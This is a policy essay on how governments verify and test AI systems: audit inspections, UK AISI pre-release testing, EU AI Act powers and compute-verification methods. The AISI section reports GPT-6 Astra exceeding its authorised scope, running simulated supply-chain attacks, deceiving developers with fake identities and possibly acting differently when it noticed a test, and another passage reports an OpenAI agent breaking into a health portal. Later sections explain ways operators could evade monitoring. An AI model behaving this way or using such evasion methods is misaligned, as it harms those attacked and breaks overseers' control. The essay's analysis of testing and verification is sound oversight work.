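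In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress responded by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later shortened to two. Roughly 200 Chinese companies, some very large, risked losing their American listings.

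The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a protocol on 26 August 2022 that let the American inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine, read complete, unredacted audit papers, keep the information they needed and interview staff. They could view but not copy a few kinds of information, such as personal data. More than 30 PCAOB employees worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had received full access.

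PCAOB inspectors examined four audits by KPMG's firm in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. In seven of the eight, the auditors had not collected enough evidence to support their opinion. The PCAOB said such high rates are not unusual in a first inspection, so they do not prove that Chinese auditors are exceptionally bad. In November 2023 it also fined two PwC firms $7 million in total because employees had shared answers to internal training tests.

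The Chinese government gave up more than it had said it could, but it also limited the risk. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Once they left, the PCAOB would have no reason to see their auditors' papers. The inspectors also worked in Hong Kong, not on the mainland. The protocol succeeded partly because the companies with the most sensitive information could leave the exchange before it took effect.

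### Checking where exports went

The US Commerce Department sends officials abroad to check whether buyers are using controlled technology as they promised. In China, under a 2004 understanding, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials accompany the US officials. A visiting official can confirm that a machine is at the stated address, compare its serial number with the export papers and ask the owner what it is for.

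The Chinese ministry often delayed these checks. In October 2022 the department announced that it would put a company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder, if a government prevented a check on that company for 60 days. After another 60 days without a check, the department could begin moving the company to the Entity List, which makes buying most American goods very difficult. Checks soon resumed, and by mid-December the department had completed enough to remove 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List.

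An end-use check shows where a machine is on a particular day, which is more useful for a machine tool that weighs several tonnes than for AI chips. A company can move chips after the visit, or rent them to somebody in another country without moving them. The officials also have export papers only for legal sales, so a smuggled chip is unlikely to be on their list.

### Which conditions AI developers could meet

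Access worked best where inspectors had a narrow question and could answer it by measuring something hard to fake. Meeting these conditions is the largest difficulty for AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse contrast AI chips with uranium, whose enrichment level shows inspectors whether it is suitable for a power station or a bomb. They add that the IAEA can decide how often to visit by estimating how long a state would need to make enough material for a weapon, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to do the same. Developers could still help by agreeing to narrow questions about declared models, such as whether a model passed a particular test before release.

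Hiding the rest should be fairly easy. A developer can log off its computers and cover its screens, as a chemical company does. It can also run the inspectors' test on its own machines and let only the score leave the building, as with the blinded instrument. The inspectors would then need some assurance that the developer had tested the right model, which is the same starting-point problem the British and Norwegians had. The PCAOB's rule that inspectors may read some papers but not copy them would give training records some protection, but less than it gives audit files, because an expert could remember a good training method more easily than a number, and the method would be more useful to a competitor.

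Hiring inspectors who work for nobody else is possible but would be expensive. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or expect to again, and governments would probably have to lend some of them, as they did to UNSCOM. A five-year secrecy agreement is long by AI standards but would be hard to enforce against an inspector who had returned to a rival country. Developers could reasonably insist on long-term contracts, a ban on joining a competitor for a year or two, and the right to reject individual inspectors, a right that states already have under IAEA agreements.

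Instruments that both sides trust do not exist yet for AI. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to monitor chips without exposing models or code, but say that many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously tested. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes much closer to ready, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Developers could allow interviews now. They could also join a trial like the one in 1988. American and Chinese testers would each measure the same two models, one from each country, and compare results. Older models would do, because the trial would test the methods and the visitors' behaviour.

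The consequences of refusing inspection are the factor developers can influence least. China allowed inspection of its companies' audit papers when they were about to lose their American listings, and it allowed end-use checks when they were about to lose access to American goods. North Korea had less to lose and kept inspectors out. An American developer that turned away Chinese inspectors would currently lose very little, because China is not an important customer for its models.

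## Government testing of foreign closed models, by invitation or by regulation

Britain cannot force an American company to let it test an unreleased model, but for most of the past three years it did not need to, because the companies agreed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers said they would let governments test new models before release. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the British government's science department. The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including one with Google DeepMind on research. Such memoranda state intentions and are not legally binding.

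According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee raised concerns in 2024 about press reports that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models. The government later promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has not done so, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still has no legal power to compel a company to share a model.

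### What the developer decides

AISI's testers normally reach a closed model through an interface. They send it prompts and let it use tools on AISI's own test machines, while the weights stay with the developer. The main difference from a paying customer's access is that the developer can remove the product's safeguards for the testers, including classifiers (separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests). If the filters stayed on, a test of hacking ability would mostly measure how well they work.

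The developer also decides which version to supply, when, and how much to tell the testers about its training. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. AISI cannot easily tell whether a later version differs in other ways without testing it again. The UK government says AISI tests models before and after deployment.

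No public rule sets a minimum testing period. When the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they warned that their time had been limited. Newer models need longer tests because they can work on one task for days. In AISI's hardest hacking test, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Twelve such runs would take about three weeks one after another, but about two days in parallel. The number of copies a tester may run at once can therefore matter as much as the number of days allowed.

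AISI passes its findings to the company, which can then fix weaknesses before release. The UK government says the findings also inform its work with national security partners and foreign counterparts. A developer that invites AISI therefore also gives the British state information about its model, some of which may never become public. People who rely on published results had to wait until after release for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published its first findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, a few weeks after the model's release, and its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after that model's release.

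### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

The September study measured the model's tendency to exceed its instructions when given the chance. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. AISI was most interested in supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. It ran the test without the model's cyber classifiers, and the simulation involved no live systems.

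GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also created false identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the task explicitly to a list of local systems, but the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

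OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI's simulations were different from AISI's. AISI's completion rate also combines willingness with ability, so a weaker model may score zero because it tried and failed. But AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attack activity overall, which ability alone does not easily explain. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Even with that doubt, a buyer of the model would want to know about a result that points the opposite way from the developer's own, and only an outside tester produced one.

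The second study measured ability. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no planned route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for general business, management and research. The defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model began on a separate computer connected to the network but had no passwords. It had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password.

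| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The time of just over five hours that several news stories gave for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a single run and was about a third of the median time.

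AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' abilities, since better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve their scores, but it would be misleading if applied to attacks on real companies. Nobody was defending the test network, its software lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The evidence best supports the conclusion that both Astra models can take over a small, well-configured network from a foothold inside it if nobody is watching. A foreign government with an ordinary account could not have reached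 even this limited conclusion.

### The White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to selected American organisations, without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

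On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint reports that a senior official said the government wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

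The security argument has some force. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, whoever has it first can repair or exploit them first, and every additional tester makes a leak slightly more likely. UK AISI has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its routine cyber tests, and on 1 October it described recent changes to the security of its evaluations. But the American official does not seem to have cited either as a reason.

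The claim that the rule was an established policy is harder to accept. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, which would fit the policy only if American agencies had finished their review even earlier. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, so even if the rule that the United States tests first were applied in good faith, it could leave Britain waiting a long time.

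The request was awkward for the companies, which had promised Britain access but depend much more on Washington. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Earlier in the year, an American order had kept Anthropic's latest models from foreign nationals.

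The British government avoided criticising Washington publicly. It said AISI was still working closely with the American government and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". De Zoete stressed that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reportedly lobbied privately for a reversal.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its access. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's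 *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

AISI went without access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after the model's release, and it is not clear whether AISI ever received it. The 17 days often given as the length of the dispute is the time between the two newspaper reports. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that pre-release access to OpenAI's models has resumed. AISI says it will also run Zero Energy on other companies' models, which will give some indication of how widely access has returned.

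The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's protection. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee also wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The separation seems wise, since developers would probably show less to testers who could also ban their products. But the committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models.

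### A Chinese request for Mythos

China has also asked for access, though much less formally. The New York Times reported that a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic about Mythos at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, the month the company announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic refused.

Beijing complains that American companies shut China out altogether. The complaint has some substance, because Chinese networks face the same risk as British ones if a model can write working exploits. China's ministries must rely on an American company's own report to decide how urgently to repair old software.

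The United States distrusts what China would do with access to Mythos. American security agencies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and would have little reason to believe that the model's answers would stay with a think tank. With its safeguards off, the model could also help Chinese intelligence find flaws in American systems, and the United States was unwilling to let even Britain go first.

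Anthropic could reasonably have refused this request even if relations had been better. The request came from a think tank, which is not a testing institute and may or may not speak for a ministry. The two governments had no agreement on who would see the results, and there was no sign that a Chinese developer would offer an unreleased model in return. China has had little access to trade, since foreign testers can download most of its leading models. That would change if Beijing restricted overseas access to them.

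### Access as a condition of sale

The European Union can regulate foreign models without an invitation if they are placed on its market. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to their providers wherever they are based. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Today's leading closed models almost certainly exceed that figure.

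The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 set out a sequence of steps it could take if it suspected, for example, that an American company's model can help unskilled users attack power stations.

The Commission can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" and then request documents under Article 91. The company must already have technical documentation covering the model's design, training process and test results, and the amount of computation used in training. The Commission may also ask for further information it needs to assess compliance. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A truthful answer would give the Commission a figure for training compute, which analysts using satellite images can estimate only to within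 a factor of several.

If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and may request access to the model through the company's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. A company could argue that weights are not source code, and the Commission could reply that they fall under "further appropriate technical means".

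Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments during another structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

The articles mostly use the word "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission may fine a company that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, so a refusal could take years to resolve, by which time the model would be obsolete.

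The Commission's first formal steps have been requests for information. These can show what a company has written about its own tests, including unpublished ones, but they do not check whether the tests were good. There seems to be no published result yet from a compulsory evaluation under Article 92, so it is unclear how a company would behave during one. It would have to provide access, but it might give the testers little help with elicitation. If the model then performed poorly, the result would be hard to interpret.

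The Act also limits what governments can do with the information. The Commission may ask for it only to enforce the Act, including its rules on systemic risk, and must protect trade secrets. A European defence ministry has no right to use these powers to compare an American model with its own systems.

### China's assessments and Australia's questions

China also makes assessment before release a condition of sale. Since August 2023, companies that have to file a public AI service with the Chinese internet regulator have also had to carry out a security assessment of it. Under a 2024 technical document, the company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Regulators can inspect the service, and the company must explain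 its training data and algorithms if they ask.

The test mainly covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights, so a model with strong hacking skills that nobody had measured could pass. Beijing also learns almost nothing about American models from the assessments, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Under the 2024 document, companies that build on another developer's model are to use one that the authorities have already registered. Even if China rewrote the test to cover dangerous capabilities, it would still have no leading American model to test.

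Australia has relied on parliamentary questioning of OpenAI, which lets a country without a testing law put a foreign developer's explanations on the public record. In September 2026, officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and opened non-public files. A committee can ask when the company learned of an incident, whom it told and what it changed afterwards, none of which a test of the model would reveal. But the committee cannot run the model to check the answers, and it would struggle to enforce a summons against an engineer in San Francisco.

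### Joint tests by government institutes

A country with few testers could gain from other governments' work. An international network of AI institutes began operating in November 2024 with ten members. They include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. In late 2025 the network took a new name that refers to the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI.

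Its first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, use of several languages and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results. In a second exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker in those languages. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

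This work makes different countries' results easier to compare, and some of it is hard for one institute to do alone, since few have staff who can judge answers in Telugu. But the exercises used models that members could already obtain. The closest thing to a joint inspection of unreleased closed models came in 2024, when only the British and American institutes worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The network does not appear to give members a right to see a model that another member has tested, and membership did not protect Britain from the request of September 2026.

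Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered a partial alternative on 30 November when he said he would open AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). If he meant training and software, AISI can provide them freely. If he meant results on unreleased American models, the developers and, in practice, Washington would probably have to agree.

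### Invitation or compulsion

So far, governments have tested models more deeply by invitation than by compulsion. AISI has tested unreleased models without their safeguards and has published findings that were awkward for the developer. The Commission's legal powers are broader, because they include access to source code and the developer cannot lawfully refuse. But these powers are mainly useful once a model is on the market, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before then. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. This may happen before release, but the Commission probably could not demand to test the model at that stage.

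| | AISI's invitation | EU AI Act | Chinese assessment | Australian questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | The developer, or Washington through it | Nobody lawfully, but a company can go to court | Nobody that wants to sell | Witnesses abroad, in practice |
| Access to the model | Interface, with safeguards off if the developer agrees | Interface, source code and perhaps more | Answers to set questions; explanations of data and algorithms | None |
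| Before release | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| If the model is not sold there | Still possible | No power to test | No power to test | Can still ask questions |

The power to compel access should make a tester more independent. AISI needs the companies to invite it back, which gives it a reason to soften bad news or focus on questions they like. Its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks is good evidence against this worry, and OpenAI gave it another model afterwards. But the evidence is limited because outsiders cannot see what AISI decided not to test or publish. The Commission depends less on the companies' goodwill, but it still needs people who can elicit a frontier model's abilities, and many of them have ties to the developers.

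A legal right should also last longer than an invitation. Washington took away Britain's access with a request to two companies and restored it the same way, whereas the AI Act can be changed only if EU member states and the European Parliament agree. But if the United States forbade a developer to show its source code to foreign officials, the company would have to break American or European law, or leave the European market. Testing through the ordinary interface would be less likely to cause that conflict, which is a reason for the Commission to begin there.

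Neither approach works well for a model that its owner does not release abroad. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so AISI was not invited to test it, and the Commission would have had no European sale to justify a demand. Supplying the model to a single European bank would probably have been enough to bring it under the Act. A law like the one the Commons committee wants would have the same weakness in Britain, whose smaller market is easier for a company to leave. As long as developers earn most of their money from models they sell widely, market access gives Europe real leverage over those models, but much less over a system that a company uses only for its own research.

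## What an AI verification agreement would check, and how

An agreement between governments could cover AI systems that a company never sells, because each government would agree to open its own developers' computers to checks. Negotiators would first have to decide what each state must prove. Each state would probably have to show that none of its developers has trained a model with more than an agreed amount of compute, that they test models before using them widely, that they keep model weights secure, and that it has no undeclared data centres.

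Baker and colleagues offer probably the fullest design for checking such claims, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review. They divide compliance into four questions about chips. Did the declared chips do the work their operator declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the same chips do anything else? Does the operator have undeclared chips?

A developer that only wants to show it tested one model has to answer just the first two questions. A state that promises to limit training has to answer all four, because it could break the promise by misdescribing a run, doing another run on the same chips or moving the run to a secret site. A state that cheats will choose the route inspectors watch least well, so strong checks on the other routes do little to make up for a weak one.

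The claim about secure weights fits this scheme least well, because the scheme leaves out most of a company's cybersecurity. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one well-guarded data centre and monitoring it closely. A simple measure would be to limit how fast data can leave the site. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, and at one megabyte per second a thief would need more than 11 days to send it out. Inspectors could check a limit on a cable far more easily than a company's whole security policy, though the limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

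### The six layers

The RAND design covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It has six layers, and each could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four questions, so a state that got past one layer would still have to get past the others.

| Layer | Equipment or declaration | What the inspector learns | How an operator could cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
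| Features inside AI chips | Built-in software that records the chip's work and signs the record | Which code, data and model each chip ran | Steal the chip's secret key or exploit a design flaw | Limited versions exist, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Devices that record samples of traffic between servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Encrypt the traffic, or keep hidden work on links without taps | Mostly designs |
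| Sensors and re-running | Power meters, a log of all work, and a separate cluster to repeat samples of it | Whether the declared work happened and explains the electricity used | Forge results, or save electricity on declared work and spend it on hidden work | Small trials |
| Whistleblower programmes | A confidential channel and regular meetings with staff | Whatever staff choose to report | Involve only a few loyal people | Could start soon |
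| Interviews | Access to staff for agreed questions | Contradictions and slips | Coach staff to lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Depends on the agency | Ordinary secrecy | Already in use |

Features inside the chip would give inspectors the most detail. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could then record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret key. But the operator has the chip in its own building and can attack it for as long as it likes. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. Intel counted 55 weaknesses that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Makers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

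Inspectors could partly make up for chips' weak security by examining a few of them in person. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for damage, since most ways of tampering with a chip leave marks. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 770 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run 13 times as large, about 60 inspections a year are enough, because the run uses more of the chips.

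Chips could also require regular permission to run, which would make a secret data centre useless. But whoever grants the permission could then switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step, but two rivals might still find the risk unacceptable.

States could use network taps without having to trust the chips, and could fit some kinds to existing clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, though the design is still schematic. Taps between servers miss traffic between chips inside the same server. To record that too, manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most closely guarded hardware.

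### What a power meter can establish

Power meters are attractive because they sit outside the chips and need no access to code. Recent research suggests they are promising for recognising training, but much less so for measuring compute.

Training has a distinctive rhythm because thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a classifier recognised 94–100% of undisguised training from physical signals. The researchers then disguised the training, for example by mixing in decoy work, but every disguise slowed it down. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) divides readings for a whole site into five-minute windows. Against most disguises, its detector found training in at least three-quarters of the windows. It also allows a false alarm in one window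 out of a hundred, or about three a day at a site doing no training. Inspectors would therefore need a quick way to follow up alarms.

A classifier helps if the agreement bans training at a site altogether. If the agreement allows training up to a limit, inspectors need to know how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that electricity use is a poor guide to this. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with as little electricity as possible and use what is saved for undeclared computing.

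In measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case hidden compute was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work in 8-bit numbers runs faster than declared work in 16-bit numbers. One constructed schedule hid at least 0.41 of capacity without raising the electricity bill. The worst case fell to 0.059 when inspectors could repeat the declared work under observed conditions and impose other restrictions. Power meters therefore seem useful mainly when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

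### People

The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. The published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and a secret training run on that scale would be hard to hide from everyone working on it. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees, so that a government could not silence an employee unnoticed. Inspectors' questions would be limited to the agreed rules. These layers also protect the technical ones, because a state that wanted to tamper with thousands of chips would need engineers to do it. The layers that rely on people will weaken if AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a cluster is doing.

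National intelligence differs from the other layers because Baker and colleagues include human sources and network intrusion in it, and an agreement would have to exclude both. An agreement that both sides could defend in public would more realistically have five full layers and a restricted version of national intelligence.

### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed in 2024 needed years of research before anyone could use them. They argue that governments can often use physical access in place of the missing technology. Chips that report their own location, for example, need a secret key that nobody can extract. Until such chips exist, inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any.

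Access to the cables can also replace a detailed record of what the chips compute. Chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip answering customers' questions sends out only short pieces of text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips, and require very slow connections to everything else. Each group could serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. A group could still train a model by itself, but 128 H100s at 40% of peak speed would need about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

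They also favour a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. In 2024 they expected that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, relies heavily on physical access. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, which is simpler than trusting any device. Koopmanschap and Barten point to a further safeguard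 in Article VII, which would require operators to switch off any hardware whose activity inspectors cannot establish. Inspectors would then keep checking that it stays off.

The numbers in the draft are reasonably consistent. At 40% of peak, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the amount of training that requires monitoring and about five years to reach the amount that is banned. But the limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would ban training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

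A low limit is also much harder to verify, because small hidden sites could exceed it. Satellites seem to find data centres reliably only above about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak performance, a site of that size would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would set a ban.

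The draft therefore depends mainly on tracking chips, which is easier for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other parts of an agreement did. A state could prove compliance with a limit of 10²⁷ far more convincingly than with one of 10²⁴, whatever the right limit is for safety.

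### A worked example: 10,000 chips for a month

Suppose a state declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s under an agreement with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors count the chips and check their serial numbers. They then apply the formula from the Colossus 2 estimate, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also recommends for customers of cloud companies, and assume that the chips ran at full speed throughout. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and 30 days are 2.6 million seconds. The most the cluster could have done is

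10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1 × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At a more realistic 40% of peak, it did about 10²⁵ operations that month. A forbidden run just above 10²⁴ would take about a tenth of that work, or 72 of the month's 720 hours. An operator that had declared other work for all 720 hours would have to invent records for those 72.

The operator must commit to a record of its work before it knows which parts the inspectors will check. For every hour, it hands over a hash, a short fingerprint of the record that changes if anyone alters the record. The record includes the state of the model at the beginning and end of the hour. The inspectors then pick hours at random, and a separate cluster that both sides trust repeats the work from the recorded starting point. Small differences from the recorded result are normal because large clusters do not add numbers in exactly the same order each time, but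 a large difference at the end of the hour means that the record is false.

If a share *s* of the hours is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false hour is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

With *s* = 0.1, checking 1% of the month (7 hours) gives a 52% chance of detection, and checking 5% (36 hours) gives 98%. The higher rate would require about 500 H100s running all month, which a government could afford. Spreading the forbidden run over a year would barely help the operator, because the inspectors would also be checking for a year and, at the 1% rate, would still have about a 51% chance of catching it.

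*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the formula to several kinds of cheating and finds that detection depends on how many pieces of work the cheat has to tamper with. An operator that falsified a single hour of work, perhaps to insert a few harmful training examples, would have a 95% chance of escaping a check of 5% of the work.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes tests of the method on small models, in which a forger invented part of a training run and a checker repeated ten segments. When 10% of the run was false, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the forgeries would pass, and 31–49% passed in the tests. When half was false, none passed. Almost all the forgeries that passed did so because the checker happened to draw only genuine segments. But the forger used a crude method, recording the same weights at the beginning and end of each false segment. A state would try to forge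 records that looked right when repeated, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

A careful cheat could avoid forging records by declaring the 72 hours as maintenance, or by claiming that its honest work runs more slowly than it does. Re-running the recorded work would then reveal no mismatch, and inspectors would have to notice that the cluster had used too much electricity. If the best result from Kimpson and colleagues applied to this cluster, the margin of 0.059 would allow 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work a month, which is more than MIRI's limit but far less than 10²⁵.

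Because the margin is a share of capacity, more computation can be hidden at larger sites. With the same margin, the operator of a cluster like Colossus 2 could hide roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, more than the 10,000-chip cluster could perform in ten months. Inspectors at the largest sites would need a much better method or continuous access to the machines.

### A test that neither side can read

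Re-running shows where a model came from, but a rival may also want to test what it can do. The developer will not hand over its weights, nor the tester its questions, so confidential evaluation puts both into a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One side rents and starts the enclave. The processor then signs a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave, and each side checks this against the software it has agreed to. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Each also submits the program it needs, and the programs run only after both sides have approved them. The enclave releases only the agreed result, to one side or both, and then shuts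 down.

If the programs themselves contain secrets, a developer can black out parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside. The tester can hide its scoring method in the same way.

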